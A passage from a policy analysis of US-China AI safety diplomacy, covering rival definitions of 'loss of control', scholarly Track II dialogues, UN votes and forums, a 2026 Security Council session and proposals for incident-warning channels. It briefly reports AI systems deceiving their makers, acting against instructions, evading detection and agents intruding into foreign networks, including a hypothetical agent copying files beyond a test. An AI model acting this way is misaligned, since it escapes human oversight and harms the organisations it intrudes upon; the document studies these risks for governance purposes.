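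The difference over "loss of control" matters more for the incident channel. The American experts define it as a situation in which people "are unable to direct or oversee an AI system". Li Qiang, a specialist in military law, uses a broader definition in Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025). Li's definition also covers any case in which a system fails to operate as people intended, and cases in which extremists use AI to learn how to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons.

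| Event | Loss of control by the American definition? | By the Chinese definition? |
|---|---|---|
| An agent does something nobody intended, and its operators stop it at once | No | Yes |
| An agent ignores its operators, who cannot stop it | Yes | Yes |
| A terrorist gets weapons instructions from a chatbot that its owners can still switch off | No | Yes |

Suppose an American laboratory's AI agent strays from a test and copies files from a Chinese university. The operators notice and shut it down within minutes. Chinese officials ask through the incident channel whether there has been a loss of control. The American officer on duty says no, because the operators could see the agent and stop it. Chinese investigators then find clear signs that the agent was doing something nobody had intended. By their definition there was a loss of control, so the American answer looks like a lie. They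 may then suspect that the rest of the American explanation could also be false and that the intrusion may have been deliberate.

A Chinese notice could mislead Americans too. If Beijing reported a loss of control involving biological weapons, it might mean that an extremist had obtained instructions from a chatbot. American officials could spend hours looking for a runaway AI system instead of the extremist.

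Officials could avoid both mistakes by leaving the term out of their notices and reporting what the system did, whether it is still running and whether anyone can stop it. This may be the most practical lesson of the glossaries. Neither definition is official. Brookings states that its definitions have no authority, and Li found no established Chinese definition of the term for AI. But Li drew on a government-backed AI safety framework, so Chinese officials may well use the term in the broader sense.

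### The 2026 work on non-state actors

The dialogue began with military AI, but in January 2026 Brookings published *AI risks from non-state actors*, a set of essays by members of both delegations on a less sensitive subject. Kyle Chan of Brookings proposed common safety guidelines for releasing models, so that criminals could not switch to whichever country's models had the weakest safeguards. He also wanted the governments to share information about people who had tried to misuse AI, including examples of their prompts. Sharing prompts would not work for downloaded models, because their developers never see them.

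Chan's third proposal was a hotline for situations in which a group attacks one country and makes the attack appear to come from the other. The case for a hotline is stronger here than in a dispute between the two states, because the accused government is innocent and wants to prove it.

Michael O'Hanlon, also of Brookings, supported these ideas but doubted that they would be enough, because laboratories and computers are harder to find than missile silos. He expected such efforts to succeed only if the major powers worked together. He also suggested that China and Taiwan find an arrangement both could accept. Although the essay was about terrorists and chatbots, this suggestion was relevant because quarrels over Taiwan have repeatedly interrupted official talks.

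The Chinese authors also agreed with much of Chan's essay. Qi Haotian wanted cooperation to begin with small, separate projects and not to hold back poorer countries' use of AI. Zheng Lefeng argued that two countries could not contain a technology that spreads so easily, and wanted them to take any understanding they reached to the United Nations. In March, the Tsinghua centre published both essays and four others in a Chinese-language report, which made the exchange easy for officials in Beijing to read.

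### What the scientists asked for

IDAIS differs in both membership and purpose. Its best-known signatories include Andrew Yao of Tsinghua, Geoffrey Hinton of Toronto and Yoshua Bengio of Montreal, all winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Yao signed the first three statements and Hinton joined at the second, according to *International Dialogues on AI Safety*. Some participants come from outside the US and China, so the group serves more to show that leading scientists in China and the West have the same fears than to negotiate between the two countries.

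IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists four meetings, and the scientists' requests became more specific with each of the first three.

| Meeting | Main requests |
|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Register powerful models, let outsiders audit them, and spend a third of AI research budgets on safety |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Ban AI that copies or improves itself without human approval, seeks power, deceives its makers, or helps with weapons of mass destruction or serious cyberattacks |
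| Venice, September 2024 | Prepare for emergencies together, make developers show that their systems will not cross these red lines, and pay for research on verification |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Require safety assurances before release, agree on red lines that others can verify, and invest in AI that is safe by design |

After drawing up prohibitions in Beijing, the scientists turned in Venice to the harder question of who would enforce them. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) calls for independent audits and ways to check developers' claims. *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, in Noema, suggests that countries could make market access depend on meeting global standards. It also calls for incident reporting, two years before Trump and Xi agreed to a channel for it. By the Shanghai meeting, the signatories thought some systems were already showing an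 ability to deceive their makers, so they had become more worried about whether a developer could trust its own tests.

The Shanghai statement appears to be the latest from IDAIS, though in September 2026 Xiao still named the group among the expert communities discussing these risks. The requests had also become harder for scientists to pursue on their own, since a university can start research on verification but only a government can keep an unsafe model off the market. The Venice and Shanghai meetings took place after the governments met in Geneva, when they had no regular talks in which to take up the proposals.

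### Whether the talks shaped policy

MacCarthy and Schonander write that the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue "helped lay the groundwork" for Geneva. An article in China-US Focus similarly credits unofficial talks with laying "an important foundation" for official ones. Neither supports the claim with testimony from an official. Brookings wrote shortly before Geneva that the dialogue was partly meant to give governments the confidence to deal with each other directly, but this does not show that it did.

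Ryan Hass, a former White House official who takes part in the dialogue, provides some of the best evidence against the claim. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), he calls the official talks of 2024 "shambolic" and "diplomatically unprepared" because the two sides arrived with different expectations. The scholars, who had already met nine times, may have helped persuade the two governments to hold the talks, but they evidently did not prepare the delegations to agree on an agenda.

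The timing better supports the claim about the nuclear statement. In April 2024, Brookings reported that both teams thought humans must keep control of the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Biden and Xi affirmed much the same principle seven months later. Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official who leads the American team, said he was proud that the presidents had endorsed an area of agreement from the dialogue, but he did not say that the dialogue caused the endorsement. Andrew Forrest, whose Minderoo Foundation helps pay for the meetings, credited the progress to the glossary.

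Forrest's version is hard to believe. The American glossary has no entry on nuclear launch decisions, and the US government had made its commitment in 2022, two years before the glossary appeared. The dialogue could not have supplied the idea, though it may have made the Chinese government more comfortable with it. Chinese experts had accepted the sentence in private without visible repercussions, and their centre had ways to tell the foreign ministry. But no official who negotiated the statement appears to have said publicly that this happened.

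The same caution applies to 2026. MacCarthy and Schonander report that Scott Bessent announced a protocol on non-state actors four months after the essays on that subject. In September the governments agreed to something like Chan's hotline. The arrival of Claude Mythos in April is a simpler explanation for Washington's new interest. Sun Chenghao of the Tsinghua centre also proposed extending human control from nuclear weapons to other strategic systems, in an essay that Xiao and colleagues published in June. Bessent described a similar extension in November, but Beijing has never confirmed it, so it would be rash to credit Sun.

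The most convincing case of influence is inside China. The Carnegie Endowment describes the creation of CnAISDA, the Chinese network for AI safety, as a victory for a small group that had long warned of catastrophic risks, and as a sign that ideas about AI safety can spread between political systems without a treaty. When the network presented itself in Paris, Yao gave a keynote speech and Fu Ying explained its mission at another event, according to AI Safety in China. People from both unofficial channels had therefore helped to bring the subject into a Chinese institution. Carnegie's assessment comes from outside the talks, so it deserves more weight than participants' praise for their own meetings. But it concerns the spread of ideas in general, and nobody has shown that Chinese officials would have acted differently without the IDAIS statements.

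### The limits, and what participants say about them

David Edelman, another former official in the Brookings dialogue, considers it an advantage that scholars cannot bind their governments. Governments can disown an idea that goes badly and adopt one that goes well. They also have little time for 100 hours of discussion or a 50-page study of every problem. His argument is sound for developing proposals, but deniability does not help in a crisis.

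Chinese participants may not be speaking only for themselves. Tsinghua CISS's *Summary and Key Outcomes China–Europe Track II Dialogue* (2026) says that the centre does research for the foreign ministry and other ministries. This does not prove that officials dictate what its scholars say. AI Safety in China cautions that published views like theirs are not government policy, though they help shape the debate. An American should probably treat a Chinese participant's agreement as a sign of what Beijing might tolerate, without assuming that it is either a free opinion or an official offer. Close ties to ministries can also help ideas reach people with authority.

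The same report, which covers a parallel dialogue with Europeans, recommends inviting defence and foreign policy officials as observers. The officials would hear the arguments directly, but scholars might speak less freely in front of them, and governments would find it harder to deny involvement.

Xiao also writes that Chinese and American researchers have fewer chances to meet, and that some fear trouble with later travel or academic exchanges if they take part. She wants more meetings online or in third countries. The pressure comes from both governments. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. American export rules can treat explaining controlled technology to a foreign expert as an export, though they generally exempt published information. Xiao also said in the 2025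 discussion that new sanctions made the dialogue harder, so the disputes that hinder official talks hinder unofficial ones too, though unofficial talks are more likely to continue.

Experts have some reason to be careful about what they tell each other. Guest and Williams (2024) warn in *Topics for track IIs* that participants could spread knowledge of how to build dangerous systems or reveal what their own side can do. In *Ahead of Beijing*, Institute for Security and Technology staff, who held preparatory meetings in Shanghai and Beijing before the May summit, respond to the broader objection that Americans should not attend at all. They argue that staying away would not reduce the risk and would leave Americans without a voice.

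The circle of participants is also small. Bengio signed IDAIS statements, chairs the *International AI Safety Report* and helped plan the research agenda in *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025). Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua also signed IDAIS statements and served on the agenda's planning committee. When these documents agree, they therefore do not represent three independent opinions. Tsinghua has an especially large role because it hosts the Chinese half of the Brookings dialogue and employs both Yao and Zhang.

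Participants can reply that trust takes years to build and that new people would have to start again each time. Hass says progress has been "jagged", with several meetings that seemed to achieve nothing before a productive one. The participants also disagree about some things. Lu doubts that present methods will lead to artificial general intelligence, and Xiao says Chinese experts argue fiercely about it. But people who think such talks are pointless rarely attend them, which may be one reason why respondents from unofficial dialogues in Kimmel's poll were more hopeful than the former officials, and organisers could invite a few of these doubters.

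## Multilateral forums where both countries sit

Unlike scholars, diplomats can commit their governments to something. American and Chinese diplomats kept meeting at AI summits and at the United Nations during the two years when official bilateral talks lapsed. If those meetings could replace the bilateral talks, the lapse would have done little harm.

### What each government has signed

The table covers the AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in Britain, the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), and the main UN votes.

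| Text or vote | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley summit, November 2023 | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul summit, May 2024 | Signed | Did not sign |
| Paris summit, February 2025 | Refused | Signed |
| New Delhi summit, February 2026 | Signed, by press accounts | Signed, by press accounts |
| REAIM, The Hague, February 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| REAIM, Seoul, September 2024 | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
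| REAIM, A Coruña, February 2026 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| US-led political declaration on military AI, 2023 | Wrote it | Did not join |
| General Assembly on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, March 2024 | Led it | Co-sponsored |
| General Assembly on access to AI, July 2024 | Supported | Led it |
| UN committee vote on autonomous weapons, November 2023 | For | Abstained |
| General Assembly on military AI, 2024 and 2025 | For, then against | Not among the opponents in 2025 |
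| General Assembly on AI in nuclear command, December 2025 | Against | Abstained |

The two governments have mostly agreed on texts that require little of them. At Bletchley both accepted that the most capable models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and both promised to keep talking. In 2024 each backed the other's resolution in the General Assembly, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Adopts Resolution on Closing Gap in Access to Artificial Intelligence*. The Geneva talks, held between those two votes, still went badly, so agreement at the UN was a poor guide to what the two governments could settle in private.

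A government can also sign a declaration while opposing what its hosts hope it will lead to. In India in February 2026, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said that "we totally reject global governance of AI", according to The Telegraph India's *We reject global AI governance*. The United States apparently signed the voluntary New Delhi declaration anyway.

Support has fallen for the REAIM summits on military AI, which began as a Dutch and South Korean initiative. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) counts more than 50 states behind the first document, more than 60 behind the second, and 40 of the 85 that attended behind the third. The third list later grew to 45, according to *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) from Spain's foreign ministry. A Reuters report in *Dawn* leaves China out of the 2023 endorsement too, but RSIS and press reports from The Hague at the time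 include it.

The A Coruña document is not binding. Its 20 principles include human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, and sharing information about national oversight "where consistent with national security". RSIS lists three recommendations from the summit's own expert commission that the final text omits: a binding agreement on human control over the use of nuclear weapons, a network of experts, and a permanent mechanism for dialogue. The permanent mechanism would have come closest to a channel between the US and China, but the endorsing states left it out even though neither country was among them.

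Neither government's reasons are clear. *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Waldersee, 2026) cites delegates who said tension between the United States and Europe made some other countries hesitate. The United States had driven the earlier summits but was not expected to lead this one, according to Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*.

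At the UN, the American position on military AI changed with the presidency. In 2024 the United States voted for a resolution that opened discussion of the subject. In 2025 it voted against a similar one, alongside Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* reports that the American delegation feared a regime of "centralised control" over the technology and over American "warfighters". The resolution passed by 167 votes to 5, but it only set up a three-day exchange of views in Geneva in June 2026. Klare (2026) notes that the United States did not attend. This was the first UN meeting devoted to military AI, and the bilateral dialogue had not yet begun, so American officials gave up a chance to hear other militaries' concerns.

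A United Nations resolution demanding human control and oversight over the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons passed by 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. The UN record lists Britain, France, Russia and the United States among the nine. China must have abstained, because RSIS reports that every nuclear-armed state either opposed the text or abstained. A year earlier, Biden and Xi had affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The resolution went further by covering whole systems, including their communications, and by tying the demand to the eventual elimination of nuclear weapons. Britain and France had also promised in 2022 to keep people in control, so a vote against the resolution is little evidence of support for automation. It does show that the nuclear powers would rather make such promises themselves than accept them from an assembly.

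States discuss autonomous weapons in a separate forum in Geneva, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which works by consensus. On 21 November 2026 its 128 members agreed to work towards an accord by 2028. Nearly 100 states wanted a binding treaty, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed one, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). Majorities in the General Assembly are just as lopsided, with one committee vote of 156 to 5 reported by Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a treaty. These votes may shape opinion over time, but they do not bind states that voted no.

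### A scientific panel and a Global Dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies for AI outside the military field. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who serve as individuals. Their main task is to write an annual summary of the evidence on what AI can do and what harm it causes. The summary may inform policy but not prescribe it. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance gives governments, companies and others a place to discuss that evidence. The Assembly scheduled the Dialogue's first two meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

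The Trump administration objected even to the panel. The Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2 on 12 February 2026, according to Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). The United States and Paraguay voted no (Associated Press' *UN Approves Scientific Panel on Impact of AI, U.S. Votes 'No'* (2026)). China has said since the Geneva talks that the UN should be the main place for governing AI.

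One of the panel's early products was a brief on AI agents, which appeared as the General Assembly opened in September. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), by New York University's Center on International Cooperation, notes that the brief gave a detailed account of the July attack on Hugging Face. The brief came out about two months after the attack, which is quick for a UN body. It gave Chinese and American officials a description of the incident that neither government had written, which could help officials who argue about what "loss of control" means.

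The panel depends on what companies choose to publish. OpenAI and METR had released detailed reports a few weeks earlier. A Chinese laboratory, or a military laboratory in any country, might publish nothing, and the panel cannot require it to.

Support for a larger UN role is also limited outside Washington. On 25 November 2026 a General Assembly committee approved a draft affirming the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss civilian AI. The United States and the European Union both objected, and the draft passed by 79 votes to 57 with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Fewer than half of the UN's 193 members voted for it.

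### The Security Council session of 23 September 2026

The Security Council held its first formal meeting on AI in July 2023, under the British presidency, and another in December 2024, under the American presidency, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). France called a further meeting, held on 23 September 2026, the day before Trump received Xi at the White House. The Center on International Cooperation describes it as the Council's first meeting specifically about the safety of increasingly capable AI systems, including the loss of human control.

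Four guests spoke. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the scientific panel, said that some companies' systems had already acted against instructions and tried to avoid detection. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that he asked for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared way to report one. Sam Altman wanted rapid systems for reporting and classifying incidents, and secure channels for governments, operators of critical infrastructure and technical experts to share information about new threats. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face proposed making companies share full records of what their agents do. Such records would help a victim tell an accident from an attack, though they could contain passwords, customers' data and details of unreleased models.

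On the day Altman made his proposal, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told reporters in New York that the OpenAI agent behind the June intrusion in his country had reached non-public files, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. No UN body had helped alert his government.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the most developed plan. In Roytburg's account, governments would start with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build systems for checking each other's commitments, and then a global alert system. Xinhua's summary presents these as areas for cooperation rather than stages, and groups the alerts with common standards for testing models.

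Most of the rules needed for a first step on AI and biological weapons already exist. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids its members, including the United States and China, from developing biological weapons by any method. In 2004 the UN Security Council required every state to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state actors. The Council could probably adopt a similar resolution on AI and biological weapons within weeks if no permanent member used its veto.

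The plan could stall over verification. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated for years over inspections, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, and the convention still has no inspectors. A global alert system does not need to wait for governments to solve a harder version of that problem, and it might never open if it did. A state can report an accident without having accepted a ban. The day after Amodei spoke, the United States and China agreed to set up an incident channel with no ban or verification system in place.

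The two governments replied very differently. Kratsios said international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The day before, in the General Assembly, Trump had rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. He also said the United States led China "by a lot" and would keep its lead, according to Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation. He then accused "certain major Powers" of seeking "digital hegemony" through monopoly, according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*.

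Trump objects to a world authority that could restrain American companies, but not to all contact with China, since his Treasury secretary proposed an incident channel to Beijing that same week. Kratsios said that the UN should concentrate on sharing best practices and that "you cannot govern technology you do not understand". That is a fair point, but it is also a good reason to support the scientific panel his government had voted against.

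Other members were also divided. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said that protecting the public could not be left to technology companies (Hürriyet Daily News, *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules*, 2026). Russia's deputy ambassador said that each state should decide for itself how to keep AI under human control, and that any dialogue should be between governments and based on consensus (Xinhua's Chinese report). Russia's position on who should decide was closer to that of the United States than to that of France, whose foreign minister wanted common rules within the UN.

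### China's new organisation and the fear of exclusion

China had meanwhile started its own forum, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, a year after Beijing first proposed the organization (Gokce, 2026, *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai*). The founders include China, Russia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Indonesia, Laos, Brazil, Venezuela, Ethiopia and Cameroon, but no major Western democracy.

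Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that Xi presented the organisation as an answer to the "Global South", the poorer countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reports that he also promised developing countries 5,000 AI training places over five years. It also describes the organisation as outside the UN system, which fits poorly with China's position that the UN should have the central role. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, did not seem to object. He attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of an initiative Xi had announced in 2023.

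Washington and Beijing cannot use WAICO for urgent messages because the United States is not a member. EIN Presswire's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) summarizes the agreement as covering cooperation, governance and safe development, but mentions no system for reporting incidents. WAICO might later help China's partners report incidents to Beijing or agree on tests for the Chinese models that many of them use.

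WAICO's more immediate importance is political, because many of its members distrust what richer countries mean by safety. Pakistan's foreign minister told the Security Council that measures taken in the name of safety "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Roytburg reads this as a complaint about American chip controls or about rules that would favour a few leading models over open ones. Fu Cong similarly said that AI should not become a game for rich countries and rich people.

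The complaint has some basis. A Biden administration rule on AI exports, which Trump later repealed, sorted countries into tiers, and Kratsios himself criticised it in India for placing partners in a "second tier". Pre-release tests can also exclude people unintentionally. A small laboratory in Lahore or Nairobi cannot pay for months of expert testing, while OpenAI and Anthropic can. Both companies also sell closed models, which would face less competition if open ones became harder to publish.

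But the complaint treats two kinds of rule as one. Export controls deny a country chips regardless of how it plans to use them. A duty to test models or report accidents falls mainly on the companies that build the models. Countries that only use AI benefit from such a duty, because they import the faults of foreign systems along with the benefits and usually have fewer specialists to deal with an intrusion. The hard case is an open-weight model that fails a test of whether it would help someone with biological weapons. Blocking its release would protect people in poorer countries but also deprive them of a cheap tool.

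China's sympathy also serves its own interests, because its companies publish most of the open models that poorer countries would lose under strict rules, and it wants the chip controls lifted. Pakistan, at least, does not treat safety only as a pretext, since it endorsed the A Coruña principles on military AI, which the United States and China did not endorse.

### Whether a forum could carry an urgent warning

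Of the four things a channel can do, the forums are best at sharing science. The panel's work can reach officials in both governments even if one of those governments voted against it. The forums can also set limits, but these are mostly vague, and the two states that matter most for AI have often declined the more specific texts. Clarifying intent is harder in public, because an ambassador who explains an accident to the Security Council is also speaking to allies, journalists and voters at home, and has a strong incentive to blame the other side.

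None of the forums has the duty office and agreed threshold needed for warnings. The summits last only a few days. The scientific panel writes reports, and the Global Dialogue's first two meetings were planned many months apart. The Security Council can meet within hours, but it cannot trace a server or tell a hospital how to remove an agent from its network.

Nuclear safety shows that a multilateral warning system is possible. Five months after the Chernobyl accident of April 1986, governments adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents. It requires states to notify the countries at risk immediately, either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency, of any accident that could send dangerous radiation across a border. Its members, which include both the United States and China, must name contact points that are always available.

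AI would be a harder subject for such a convention. Hiding a nuclear accident gains a government little time because other countries can detect the radiation, as Swedish monitors did before Moscow admitted the Chernobyl accident. An AI agent in a foreign network may leave no evidence of where it came from. Nuclear notices are also fairly safe to share, since they cover winds and radiation doses, but a notice about an AI attack might describe a software flaw that criminals could exploit if any of 193 governments leaked it. An agency would have to send the technical details only to the affected countries and a notice without them to the rest.

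Such an agency would have the advantage of including countries other than the United States and China. A direct line between Washington and Beijing does not help Australia when an American AI agent enters one of its portals, or France when it wants to know whose software helped to spoil its frozen food. Third countries will often be the victims, and some will hold evidence that Washington or Beijing lacks.

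An outsider may also be able to reach both rivals when they will not speak to each other. On 24 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, the acting UN secretary-general, U Thant, sent identical appeals to Kennedy and Khrushchev to suspend the American blockade and the Soviet arms shipments. The next day he asked them to keep their ships apart, and both agreed. The exchange took days, and it worked because both leaders wanted to avoid a clash at sea. Still, Beijing might take a UN official's call about an AI accident when it would refuse one from the Pentagon.
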